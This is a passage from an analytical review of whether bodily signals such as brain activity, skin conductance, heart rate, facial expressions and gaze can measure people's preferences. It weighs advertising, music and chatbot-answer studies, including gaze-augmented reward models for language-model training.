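The questionnaires were by far the best single set of measures. Adding sweat, heart rate and breathing explained almost no extra variation, so the adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors, fell. The unadjusted R², calculated from the adjusted figure, was about 0.80 with and without them.

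Heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweat) seem to have failed for different reasons. Advertisements that slowed people's hearts more also tended to score higher on liking (a correlation of 0.37) and intention to buy (0.46), so heart rate partly duplicated the questionnaires. Skin conductance did not correlate significantly with any questionnaire measure, and it did not predict sales.

Supporters of sensors have some fair objections. The questionnaire averages came from six times as many people as the averages for the bodily signals, so they contained less random error. The researchers also averaged each signal over the full 30 seconds, which could hide a strong reaction to one scene. And with only 26 advertisements, they could easily have missed a small but real contribution from the bodily signals.

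The small sample also weakens the favorable fMRI result. With the scanner data included, the regression had 18 predictors and a constant for 26 advertisements, and its unadjusted R² was about 0.96. Part of that fit is probably chance, because the elasticities were rough estimates (one was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.27) and brain scans could match the errors in a sales model only by chance. The improvement also just misses the usual 5% significance threshold after a strict correction for testing five methods.

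### Later tests

Seven years later, Venkatraman and others worked with the market research company Ipsos on a larger study. The study, reported in *The heart, brain, and body of marketing* (Baldo, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2022), recorded sweat, heart rate and EEG, among other things, from the same 93 people as they watched 20 advertisements. Skin conductance closely matched people's own ratings of how aroused the advertisements made them (a correlation of 0.81 across advertisements), which is something people could report without being measured. Skin conductance did not track how pleasant they found the advertisements or predict how effective the advertisements were. Ipsos had scored effectiveness for 15 of the 20 by testing whether other viewers remembered the brand and wanted to buy it.

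Heart rate and an EEG measure did somewhat better, each accounting for about 21% of the variation in effectiveness, but neither result was statistically significant. People's ratings of pleasantness and arousal did not predict effectiveness, which counts against asking people, or at least against asking only about their feelings. On the other hand, the effectiveness score itself came from a survey, although Ipsos says it has been validated against independent sales models.

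Baldo and colleagues also report that when people watched emotional film clips, their hearts slowed more for unpleasant material, with a correlation of −0.87 between pleasantness and the time between heartbeats. For the advertisements, the correlation was 0.01. The researchers explain that the advertisements differed little in pleasantness because none was really unpleasant. Two competent chatbot answers would probably differ even less.

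The evidence for fMRI has grown stronger. Cooper, Coronel and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI studies, with 572 people and 739 messages, from health campaigns to film trailers. According to Penn Today's *Brain activity reveals what makes persuasive messages stick*, activity in regions linked to reward and to thinking about other people predicted, on average, how effective a message would be. Venkatraman is one of the co-authors, so this is not a fully independent check on the 2015 result, but it uses far more data. Every study in the pool used a scanner, so the analysis does not support using wristbands or webcams.

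### Software that reads viewers' faces

Webcams are much cheaper than scanners, and *Face reading technology* (Karapanagiotis, Krause and Krick, 2026) claims that a webcam can outperform people's own reports of their emotions. In the study, 103 people saw advertisements for six kinds of confectionery, as either videos or posters, while FaceReader 9 scored their expressions five times a second. FaceReader 9 is a later version of the program that had struggled to detect displeasure in people viewing photographs. Afterwards, participants answered questions about the products and the emotions they had felt, then chose between the products in all 15 possible pairs and picked one to take away.

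According to the study's summary, facial data significantly improved predictions of both kinds of choice, compared with self-reported emotions. Among the models that also used the answers about the products, accuracy rose most for pairs of products after video advertisements, from 81% to 96%. But that comparison used the best result from many combinations of settings and test samples, and picking the best result usually overstates a method's accuracy.

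The researchers also ran a stricter test, repeatedly training neural networks on some participants and testing them on others. In each case, the networks also had the answers to the product questions.

| Choice predicted, for new people | Simple baseline | With self-reported emotions | With facial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a pair, all participants | 50.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Product to take away, all participants | 20.9% | 27.7% | 30.2% |
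| Product to take away, after videos | 19.2% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| Product to take away, after posters | 23.6% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

For pairs, the task closest to training a preference model, the gain was 0.3 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Only the gain of 3.6 points for products taken away after videos was statistically significant (p = 0.028). That was one of six comparisons, and it used data from 48 people whom the researchers divided in 100 ways, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests. The two sets of predictions also came from different kinds of network, and the one for facial data could follow changes over time, which may explain some of the difference.

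These comparisons replace one source of emotional data with another, so they don't show how much facial data adds to the product questions, which included whether people liked the product and would buy it. A simpler model, which comes closer to testing this, matched 79% of the choices between pairs using the product questions and basic information about the advertisements. The figure was still 79% when either self-reported emotions or facial data was added. Karapanagiotis and colleagues have evidence that a camera could replace a list of questions about emotions without losing accuracy. That would save participants some time, but it is a smaller claim than saying a camera can read preferences that people cannot express.

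### Which biases a sensor avoids

The case for bodily measures is strongest when people have a reason to hide their opinions. A participant may praise an advertisement to please the interviewer, or deny any interest in an embarrassing product. Karapanagiotis and colleagues suggest that facial data could be especially useful for hygiene products and political affiliations. Skin conductance would avoid the problem of concealment better than a camera, because people can control their facial expressions.

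Sensors also avoid some common problems with questionnaires. People don't have to remember what they felt, as they did in the confectionery study, which asked about emotions only after they had seen all six advertisements. Sensor readings don't depend on how a question is worded or on whether one person's 6 out of 7 means the same as another's.

Most of these advantages shrink when people choose between two chatbot answers. The rater votes on anonymous text seconds after reading it, so there is little to remember and nobody obvious to be polite to. Choosing one of two also removes differences in how people use a scale. Politeness could still matter if a user had to tell a talking assistant directly that its advice was poor. A developer could test this by comparing the votes people cast during the conversation with those they cast privately afterwards, which would cost less than buying sensors.

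Other biases would remain if researchers measured bodily signals instead of asking people. If people like flattery or familiar brands, that preference may affect their bodies as well as their votes. A sample of students would be no more representative. Tiredness also affects both methods, since the tenth advertisement may bore people whichever one is used. Sensors also add errors, such as those caused by room lighting, movement and assumptions built into the software about what facial expressions mean.

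The claim that people cannot say what they want is stronger for advertising than for chatbots. A viewer may not know whether an advertisement will lead her to buy a different shampoo later. She is better at judging whether she finds a paragraph helpful. Yet even for purchases, where the claim should favour sensors, Venkatraman and colleagues found that asking people worked best.

### Predicting a crowd and predicting one person

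Advertisers want to know how a market will respond, so they can average the reactions of everyone in the laboratory. Averaging reduces random error, but it also removes the differences between people's tastes, which a developer of a personal assistant would want to keep.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, describe the value of an option to a person as the sum of two parts:

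value to this person = value shared with others + value particular to this person

In one of their experiments, 37 people in a scanner decided whether to fund projects on a crowdfunding site, and the researchers used the results to forecast the choices of 2,956 people online. The scanned people's own choices did not significantly predict what the larger group would fund, but activity in their nucleus accumbens did. The nucleus accumbens is part of the reward region that had predicted sales in the 2015 study. Its activity predicted the choices even of online participants who differed most from the scanned group in age, income and similar characteristics, whereas the scanned people's choices predicted only those of participants who resembled them. In a second experiment, on choosing videos, nucleus accumbens activity was also the better predictor. This is good evidence that a brain signal can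 sometimes predict a market's choices better than the sampled people's own choices do, at least when the sample is small and unlike the market.

Another region, the medial prefrontal cortex, predicted the choices of the people in the scanner but not those of the crowd. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that it reflects more personal considerations, which vary from person to person and cancel out or mislead in a forecast. A signal that predicts individual choices can therefore fail to predict a market. *When Brain Beats Behavior*, an earlier crowdfunding study, notes three previous forecasts based on the nucleus accumbens, for songs, advertisements and small loans. Only the one for loans had directly compared individual choices with those of a crowd.

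An invented example shows how much the target matters. Suppose that shared value accounts for 30% of the variation in how people judge a set of answers, and personal taste for the other 70%. A sensor picks up only the shared part, and the random noise in one person's reading has nine times the variance of that part. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the sensor would put pairs of answers in the right order this often:

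| Reading | Order preferred by the crowd on average | Order preferred by one person |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 60% | 56% |
| Average of 30 people | 84% | 66% |
| Free of noise | 100% | 68% |

With 30 people, the sensor would be a good guide to what people like overall. But for one person it could never exceed 68%, however many others the company measured, because it doesn't detect that person's own taste.

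Averaging responses across people also suits advertising because millions of people see the same advertisement, whereas an AI's answer to a question about someone's own mortgage may have only one reader. A developer who wanted a general preference model could pay 30 people to read the same answers while wearing sensors, and Genevsky and colleagues found that 20 to 25 people were enough for their forecasts. But those 30 people could also vote on the answers, and averaging makes votes more reliable too. The sensors would have to improve on those votes, and the evidence that any bodily measure can do so comes mainly from scanners that weigh several tonnes, rather than from wearable sensors.

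## AI-generated music and empathetic agents: arousal compared with liking

Advertisers can check a bodily signal against sales, but music and conversation rarely have such an outcome, so researchers have to ask people what they liked to find out whether a signal reflects liking. Two experiments published in 2025 recorded bodily reactions to AI-generated soundtracks and to an AI agent with a human face. Bodily signals differed between versions in both experiments, but only the agent experiment asked people how much they liked each version.

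### Three soundtracks for the same videos

Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, chose 14 video clips of up to 23 seconds, including a wildlife documentary, a boy playing dangerously with an axe and an ice cream advertisement. Ten people first watched the clips in silence, rated how pleasant and how arousing each was, and suggested words to describe it and music to go with it.

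The researchers used these answers to give each clip three alternative soundtracks. For the human-composed one, they chose the piece from a library of 110 pieces of film music with emotional ratings closest to the clip's. Stable Audio, a music generator, made the other two, one from a detailed prompt about the clip's content, mood and musical style, and the other from a simple prompt based only on the emotional ratings.

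Each of the 88 participants watched all 14 clips with one kind of soundtrack, assigned at random. An eye tracker recorded pupils and blinks, and a sensor on the hand measured the skin. After each clip, participants reported how pleasant and arousing it was, how well the music fitted, and how familiar it seemed.

| Average | Human music (29 people) | AI music, detailed prompts (29) | AI music, simple prompts (30) |
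|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 |
| Blinks per minute | 14.1 | 16.8 | 11.6 |
| Skin impedance (thousand ohms) | 345 | 439 | 287 |
| Reported arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Reported valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Fit with the video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| Familiarity (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

Pupils were wider with AI soundtracks than with human music, by 0.18 mm when the prompts were detailed and 0.12 mm when they were simple. Participants also reported more arousal with both kinds of AI soundtrack. Valence, or pleasantness, hardly differed (p = 0.955). At first sight, this matches the pattern found with emotional pictures, where pupil size varies with arousal rather than pleasantness.

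The differences in reported arousal were small. Fišer and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes, but their averages and standard deviations imply differences of 0.21 standard deviations for detailed prompts and 0.29 for simple ones. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a random rating of simple-prompt music would be higher than a random rating of human music about 58% of the time.

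A similar calculation isn't possible for pupil size because the published standard deviations, 6 to 7 mm, are too large to be right. Human pupils are never much wider than 9 mm, and measurements between 0 and 9 mm cannot have a standard deviation above 4.5 mm. Either the figures contain a mistake or the analysis included faulty readings.

### The skin result points the other way

Skin impedance is how strongly the skin resists a small current. Sweat lowers it, so high impedance (low conductance) is usually interpreted as low arousal. Impedance was highest with AI music made from detailed prompts, about 27% higher than with human music. It was lowest with AI music made from simple prompts, though not significantly lower than with human music.

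Some press coverage reversed this result. *AI soundtracks stir stronger emotions than music composed by humans* (2025) reports that the detailed-prompt music "boosted galvanic skin response", a common name for skin conductance. The mistake is understandable, since a caption in the original paper also says this soundtrack produced the highest response levels. But it was impedance that rose, and the results section correctly describes the music as less arousing by this measure. Valls (2025), in *AI-generated music is more exciting, according to a UAB study*, gives the simpler version that newspaper readers saw.

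For simple prompts, pupil size and participants' ratings support describing the AI music as more exciting than human music, and the skin result does not contradict this. For detailed prompts, pupil size and ratings indicate more arousal than for human music, while the skin response indicates less. Pupils also widen with mental effort, and Fišer and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar AI music takes more effort to process, so the detailed-prompt music may have been harder to take in without being more exciting. That would explain why the pupil and skin results differ, but not why participants reported higher arousal. The researchers suggest that those reports may have been inaccurate, for example because participants gave socially desirable answers or lacked awareness of their feelings.

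A simpler possibility is that the groups differed by chance in their members' usual skin impedance and pupil size. Each participant heard only one kind of music, and the researchers compared raw readings rather than changes from each person's baseline. A few people with very dry hands could raise a group's average impedance whatever music it heard.

The statistical tests don't account for the similarity between one person's readings across clips. Someone with dry hands during one clip probably has dry hands during the next. The researchers must have counted each of the 1,232 viewings (88 people times 14 clips) as independent, because the test results are far too strong for 88 separate data points that overlap so much.

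Suppose, as an invented example, that lasting differences between people account for 80% of the variation in a signal. Fourteen viewings by one person would then provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and each test statistic should be divided by about 3.4. The statistics for the two pupil differences would fall from 4.5 and 3.3 to about 1.3 and 1.0, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. The statistic for the difference in skin impedance between detailed-prompt and human music would fall from 6.5 to 1.9, just below the threshold. The study is therefore weak evidence that either AI soundtrack changed people's bodily signals.

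### What a preference model would have learned

Fišer and colleagues say they did not ask participants which music they preferred because each person heard only one kind of soundtrack. They speculate that people might prefer the human music, because other research links familiarity with preference. The rating closest to a judgement of quality was how well the music fit the video, and AI music made from detailed prompts scored significantly higher on this than the other two kinds.

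A biometric preference model trained on these recordings would still have produced a ranking, but the order would have depended on which bodily response the developer chose as a sign of preference.

| Assumed sign of preference | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider pupils | AI, detailed prompts | AI, simple prompts | Human |
| More sweat | AI, simple prompts | Human | AI, detailed prompts |
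| Less sweat | AI, detailed prompts | Human | AI, simple prompts |
| Better reported fit (for comparison) | AI, detailed prompts | Human | AI, simple prompts |

Some adjacent rankings in this table are based on differences that were not statistically significant. Even so, a developer who equated arousal with approval would draw opposite conclusions about the detailed-prompt music from the pupil data and the skin data. Blinking would not resolve the conflict, because Fišer and colleagues cite research linking frequent blinking to aversion and other research linking it to relaxation.

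The three soundtracks rank in the same order from least to most sweat, from most to least blinking, and from best to worst reported fit. The researchers suggest studying the three measures together, since music that fits a video may be easier to process and more relaxing. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but three soundtracks provide very little evidence for it, because two unrelated measures would rank three items in the same or exactly reverse order a third of the time.

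The results are also weak evidence about AI music in general. The human pieces were written for other films, and the researchers matched them to the clips by emotional ratings alone, whereas the detailed prompts for the AI music described what was on the screen. In *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of 18 listener studies, He and Sun (2026) point out that comparisons between different pieces cannot separate the effect of AI from differences in composition, production or familiarity. Fišer and colleagues made their soundtracks in early 2024 and note that music generators have improved greatly since.

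### Preferring one piece and finding another more effective

In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, a study at the MIT Media Lab, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) played four one-minute instrumental pieces to 152 people online. Two were meant to be calming and two upbeat. In each pair, the AI generator Suno had made one piece, and Myndstream, a wellness music company, had composed the other from the same brief. Listeners said which piece in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the intended emotion.

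| Question | AI piece | Human piece |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Which is more effective? | 33.9% | 58.9% |

The remaining answers were "neither" or unclear. Of the listeners who preferred the human piece, 89% also found it more effective, but only 55% of those who preferred the AI piece found the AI piece more effective. The preference for AI music came from the calming pair, where 60.5% of listeners chose it, compared with 42.1% in the upbeat pair.

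MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* used no sensors. Listeners reported both their preferences and the music's effectiveness, so the result shows that two reported criteria can diverge, although the study presents it as a gap between feeling and saying. The team plans to measure heart rate and skin conductance in later work.

Judging a piece effective also differs from feeling its effect, since a listener can recognise a cheerful tune without being cheered up. When participants rated their own feelings after each piece, the advantage of human music was smaller. The calming pieces did not differ significantly in how relaxed and peaceful they made people feel. The upbeat human piece made people feel more energetic and lively, except in a group that had been misinformed about who composed it. An earlier version of the paper, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's *Exploring Listeners'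 Perceptions of AI-Generated and Human-Composed Music for Functional Emotional Applications* (2025), reported no significant differences in emotional response.

The study compared only two pairs of pieces, so its percentages may reflect those particular pieces more than AI music in general. Myndstream had an interest in the outcome. It employed Ray Chaudhuri, wrote the briefs, composed the human pieces and supported the research with a gift, although Lecamwasam collected and analysed the data independently.

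Preference and judged effectiveness agreed about 71% of the time, so a sensor that perfectly identified which piece a listener found more effective would identify the preferred piece only about 71% of the time. A company that sells a relaxation app might reasonably care more about effectiveness, but it would then need to test its sensor against effectiveness and stop describing the result as preference. Ratings can also conflate different criteria. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri note that MusicRL, which applied RLHF to a music generator, assessed the music on a single five-point scale covering fit with the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal.

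### Reactions to the composer's identity

Listeners' preferences also depended on who they thought had composed the music. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri gave one group correct labels, gave another false ones, and asked a third to guess. For the calming pair, 41% of the correctly informed listeners preferred the AI piece, compared with 72% of those told a human had composed it. Of the 34 people in the guessing group who preferred the calming AI piece, 32 thought a human had composed it. Some may have guessed that a human composed whichever piece they liked, but that cannot explain the difference between the two labelled groups, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

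Experiments that play identical audio under different labels show that liking can change without a matching change in arousal. He and Sun summarise one in which 120 people heard the same piano recordings attributed to either a human pianist or an AI piano. They liked the recordings less and rated their quality lower when they thought AI was playing, but their reported arousal changed little or not at all. A sensor that measured only arousal would have missed this drop in approval.

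In another pair of experiments in the review, listeners appreciated music less and showed less of the calming parasympathetic activity when they believed that AI had made it. The original researchers interpreted this as a response to a threat, and the effects were stronger in people who regard creativity as uniquely human. This result is more encouraging for sensors, because the bodily signal and approval fell together. But the music was the same, so both drops were responses to a belief about the composer. If a developer used the signal to score music, the model would learn to mark down sounds that listeners associate with AI, whatever their quality. Votes would have the same bias, so using a sensor instead would not remove it.

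### An agent that mirrors the user's emotions

In *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025) studied how 23 people reacted to conversations with two versions of a "digital human", an animated woman on a screen. She showed them emotional pictures, from the same library that many of the picture studies used, and asked about their feelings and related experiences. Both versions had the same face and voice. The neutral version gave neutral replies and showed no expression while the person spoke.

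The empathetic version responded to the person's bodily signals. Every five seconds, software analysed the last 20 seconds of EEG, pulse and skin conductance and classified the person's arousal and valence as high or low. The agent showed a matching expression, such as strong happiness for high arousal and positive valence, or sadness for low arousal and negative valence. It chose among prewritten replies based on the emotion the software detected most often while the person spoke.

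Heart rate variability was higher and skin conductance responses were larger with the empathetic agent. None of the EEG measures differed significantly. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that talking created too much electrical noise in the EEG, or that the mental work common to both conversations hid any difference.

Participants also reported significantly more rapport with the empathetic agent and liked it more, but they did not rate the quality of the interaction significantly higher. The questions about quality, such as whether the conversation was smooth, enjoyable and free of out-of-place remarks, come closer to measuring what participants thought of the agent's output than liking for the agent does. A developer who used skin conductance to choose between the two agents would have picked the one participants liked more, but they did not clearly judge it better to talk to.

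The match with liking is also weaker evidence than it appears, because with only two agents, a signal that differs between them for some unrelated reason has an even chance of being higher for the one people like. Thirteen measures of heartbeat timing differed significantly, but they all come from the same heartbeats, so they are not independent confirmations.

### Voice, novelty and talking

The agent's voice is unlikely to explain the differences, because it was the same in both versions and the software could not vary its tone. The words and facial expressions differed, so people may have responded to a livelier agent, whether or not she understood them.

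The agent often misjudged people's emotions. The combined signals matched people's own reports of high or low arousal 69% of the time, and of positive or negative valence 57% of the time. If errors in the two were independent, the software identified both correctly only about 40% of the time. People may therefore have liked the agent because it showed expressions, whether or not those expressions matched their emotions. A third version that showed expressions at random would have tested this, much as Liu and colleagues tested their help system against random adjustments.

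Novelty is another plausible explanation. Some participants said afterwards that the empathetic agent had made them nervous, and a few called it weird. One said they would expect a neutral reaction from a stranger or a machine. Saffaryazdi and colleagues acknowledge that such feelings may have contributed to the larger skin responses, which they otherwise attribute to enjoyment and engagement. Skin conductance could have risen whether a participant was charmed or unsettled.

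The heart data don't show which it was. The researchers interpret higher heart rate variability as a sign of less stress and better control of emotions. But people's hearts also beat more slowly on average. A slower heartbeat and more sweat also occur together when people pay attention to a striking picture, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

Talking could have affected both signals. It changes people's breathing, which affects their heart rate variability, and speaking about something personal can make them sweat. If people gave the empathetic agent longer or more personal answers, both signals could have risen even in someone who disliked it. Saffaryazdi and colleagues did not analyse the audio, but they recorded the conversations, so they could still measure how long people spoke to each agent and correct for it.

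The agent also responded to the same signals that the researchers later compared. When the software detected high arousal, the agent showed a stronger expression, which could have raised arousal further. This loop would increase the difference in arousal between the agents whether people enjoyed the stronger expressions or found them alarming.

Participants rated the agent's empathy and the suitability of its expressions after every conversation, and sensors recorded their bodily signals throughout. The study reports how the ratings and the signals differed between the agents, but not whether a person's signals rose in the conversations they rated more highly. The researchers describe their dataset as publicly available, so others could check this.

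## Eye movements and mouse movements on chatbot answers

People can choose where to look, so gaze is a form of behaviour, unlike sweating or a change in heart rate. But readers rarely plan each glance, so gaze still appeals to developers who want feedback without asking for it. Gaze studies have also tested how bodily signals relate to opinions more directly than studies of music or animated agents did. In several recent studies, people compared two AI outputs while an eye tracker or webcam recorded where they looked, then said which they preferred.

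### What long attention can mean

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each rest is called a fixation. Readers skip some words and jump back to reread others. Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on an area, such as a word, an image or a whole answer.

Long dwell times have several possible causes. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give her four-year-old, and she looks at the sentence that gives the dose for five seconds. She may be memorising the number, struggling to understand a badly written sentence, or checking the dose against the packet because she suspects it is wrong. The eye tracker records five seconds in each case. She would probably approve of the answer in the first case and disapprove in the second, while in the third her opinion would depend on whether the dose matched the packet. Rereading is just as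 ambiguous. Pupil size, which many eye trackers also record, would show at most that she was alert or working hard.

### Looking at what one is about to pick

*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that tracked the eye movements of 30 people as they each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. Participants saw a description with two images side by side, pressed an arrow key to choose one, and rated their confidence. They took 11 seconds per pair on average. The researchers had removed images with severe faults, so most pairs differed only subtly.

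For most of the last few seconds before choosing, people looked at the two images almost equally. In the final second, their gaze shifted towards the image they chose, and they were looking at it about 80% of the time when they pressed the key. Psychologists had already found this shift, called the gaze cascade, in other kinds of choice.

The researchers then trained a model to predict each choice from gaze alone and tested it on people whose data was not used in training. The location of the last fixation alone predicted 76% of choices, and the other measures together predicted 67.6%. Always guessing the image on one side would have been right 50% of the time, because the researchers randomised the positions.

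The 76% result is of little use to a developer, because by the last fixation the person has usually decided and is about to press the key. Detecting the vote slightly early saves the rater no effort. In ordinary chatbot use, there would be no vote to detect, because people see one answer and don't choose between answers.

The 67.6% looks more promising, and Papadopoulos and colleagues take it as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. But they removed only the location of the last fixation, so the dwell times still included the final second. On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during the last second, and people look only at the images, that second alone adds 0.65 seconds to the chosen image and 0.35 to the other.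 This difference of 0.30 seconds would be more than enough to explain the 0.17. A better test would discard the last two or three seconds of each recording and predict the choice from the rest.

Gaze may be more useful for showing how sure people are. Participants switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. High-confidence choices could be identified from the number of switches with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. A developer could give less weight to votes that followed a lot of switching. The developer could also ask raters how confident they were, as this study did, which takes one more key press.

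### Reading one answer at a time

Showing answers one after the other keeps the final choice out of the recording. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 24 people, all with at least a master's degree. Each participant read a question, read and rated two answers one at a time, and then chose between them. The answers came from OASST1, a public collection of chatbot conversations that volunteers had already rated, and the researchers picked the two most contrasting answers to each question.

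Readers spent more time per word on rejected answers than on chosen ones and fixated on each word more often. The difference in reading time was 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took longer per word in about 58% of pairs. For the 107 pairs on which all the readers agreed, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations, which under the same assumption means the rejected answer took longer in about 60% of pairs.

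The labels "chosen" and "rejected" come from the original volunteers' ratings, and the researchers kept them because developers would use them to train a model. The main comparison therefore relates the gaze of 24 readers to other people's ratings, and a reader who preferred the "rejected" answer counts as having rejected it.

Another possible explanation is that the rejected answers had more fixations per word because they were shorter, whether or not anyone disliked them. In a separate study of chatbot users, Chang and colleagues found that people given a short answer reach the end quickly and reread it, which adds reading time per word. Word length cannot explain the result, since the chosen answers also had longer words, which take longer to read. Comparing pairs of answers with equal numbers of words would help to show whether answer length does.

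A developer also has to decide whether to measure time per word or time per answer, because the two measures can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a reader spends 0.25 seconds a word on a 100-word answer and 0.3 seconds a word on a 60-word answer. The first takes 25 seconds and the second takes 18, so the longer answer gets more time in total but less per word. Chang and colleagues found that people tended to spend more time on answers they liked, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent more time per word on answers others had rejected. Both findings can be true, but a preference model would need to treat more total time as a good sign and more time per word as a bad one.

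OASST-ETC also recorded skin conductance and released the data. Other researchers could use it to test whether skin conductance is related to which chatbot answers readers chose, which the picture and advertising experiments could not show.

*GREAT* (Gaze Responses for Evaluating AI Texts) is a dataset presented at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. It contains 487 valid pairs of recordings from 38 people who read English texts, including some by Alpaca-13B, an early open language model. Each word has gaze data and linguistic annotations. The annotations could help researchers check how much of a difference in reading time comes from rare or difficult words, which a computer can identify without gaze data.

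### Gaze that no reader produced

The best-known attempt to put gaze into a preference model is GazeReward, which Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) describe in *Seeing Eye to AI*. It reports large improvements, but the gaze data did not come from people reading the answers. Another AI model generated them from the text. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers take a question and two answers that people have already compared, from OASST1 or a similar collection called HelpSteer2.
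2. A gaze-prediction model receives the question and one answer. For each piece of text, it estimates how a typical reader's eyes would behave. One of the two prediction models tested estimates total reading time. The other estimates five measures, including the length of the first fixation and the number of fixations.
3. A small neural network converts these estimates into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same size as the ones the preference model uses to represent text.
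4. The software either places the gaze vectors in front of the text vectors, with markers around them, or adds each gaze vector to the matching text vector.
5. The preference model, built from an open language model such as Llama 3 8B, turns the combined input into one score for the answer.
6. Training raises the score of the answer people preferred relative to the other, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The gaze-prediction model does not change.

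The researchers compared each preference model with a version trained on the text alone. The table gives the best result among the combinations of gaze measures and methods they tried.

| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with generated gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with generated gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
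| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Choosing the best of several results exaggerates the improvement, but every combination in the comparison beat the text-only version. The improvement is probably real. It cannot come from information about a reader's opinion, though, because the gaze-prediction model had only the text to work with. If g(text) stands for the generated gaze measures, then

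P(choice given text and g(text)) = P(choice given text)

Although an ideal text-based model would gain nothing from g(text), a real model trained on about 6,000 pairs can still benefit, because the gaze estimates summarise properties of the text, such as word length and rarity, in a convenient form. The extra network may also help. Replacing the gaze estimates with simple measures of word length and rarity, or shuffling the estimates between answers, would help to show which explanation is right.

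The prediction models were trained on data from real readers, so they do give the preference model some information about how people read. But those readers were reading other texts, and the prediction for a given answer is the same whoever reads it and whether or not they like it. The OASST-ETC study also tested one of the two prediction models against its 24 readers. For the answers on which the readers agreed, real reading times differed by 0.26 standard deviations between chosen and rejected answers, while the model's generated times differed by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

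Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for preference models. The Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41% with text alone to 60.5%, which they report as a gain of 47%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the text-only version was below chance, and almost half of the gain only brought the model up to chance.

Generated gaze could still reduce the computation needed for training. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) reports that it made RLHF converge faster while maintaining or slightly improving performance. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) used gaze recorded from real readers to add a term to the training objective, but it concerned whether sentences were linguistically acceptable, a narrower question than whether a reader likes an answer.

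### A webcam, a mouse and two chatbots

The June 2026 study by Chang and colleagues comes closest to ordinary chatbot use. It cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a usable signal from the rest would be valuable. The researchers paid crowd workers to talk to chatbots on their own computers while a webcam estimated where they were looking and software tracked the mouse, both about ten times a second.

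Workers picked topics they wanted to learn about from a list of Wikipedia titles that the researchers expected people to have heard of but not to know well. They asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on each topic. The answers came from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude Sonnet. In one kind of task, workers saw a single answer, scored it from 1 to 5 and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. In the other, they compared two answers side by side. The researchers excluded 24 of the 83 workers after checking how much of each answer they had looked at and how well they could summarise it. That left 59 workers, 641 single-answer tasks and 695 comparisons.

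The researchers calculated how long the eyes and the mouse spent on each answer, how far down they went, and where they were at different times. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, used these measurements to predict which answer the worker preferred. The text-only models were a language model prompted directly for a preference and several preference models trained on the workers' votes.

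| Information used for side-by-side comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training | 53.0% |
| Text, judged by Gemma 4 31B without training | 55.0% |
| Text, with a small trained preference model | 55.5% |
| Mouse, gaze and text lengths, all measures | 60.7% |
| Gaze and text lengths, selected measures | 60.9% |
| Mouse and text lengths, selected measures | 62.7% |
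| Mouse, gaze and text lengths, selected measures | 64.2% |

The reported improvement from 55% to 64% is probably too high, because the comparisons used for testing had also helped to choose the measures. To get the 64.2%, the researchers trained a forest on all the data, kept the 50 most useful measures, and then tested those measures on parts of the same data. The forest that used every measure avoided this problem and reached 60.7%, which is still about 36 more correct comparisons out of 695 than the text-based model got.

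The text-based model was also at a disadvantage because it learned from only about 556 comparisons at a time. Predictions from the text of Prolific's conversations, with tens of thousands of votes, reached about 66%. But the people and answers were different, and Claude and Gemma, which needed no training examples, did no better here than the small model. The workers' preferences seem to have been hard to predict from the text, perhaps because all the answers were competent and the workers knew little about the topics. For the same reason, their preferences are poor evidence of whether the answers were correct.

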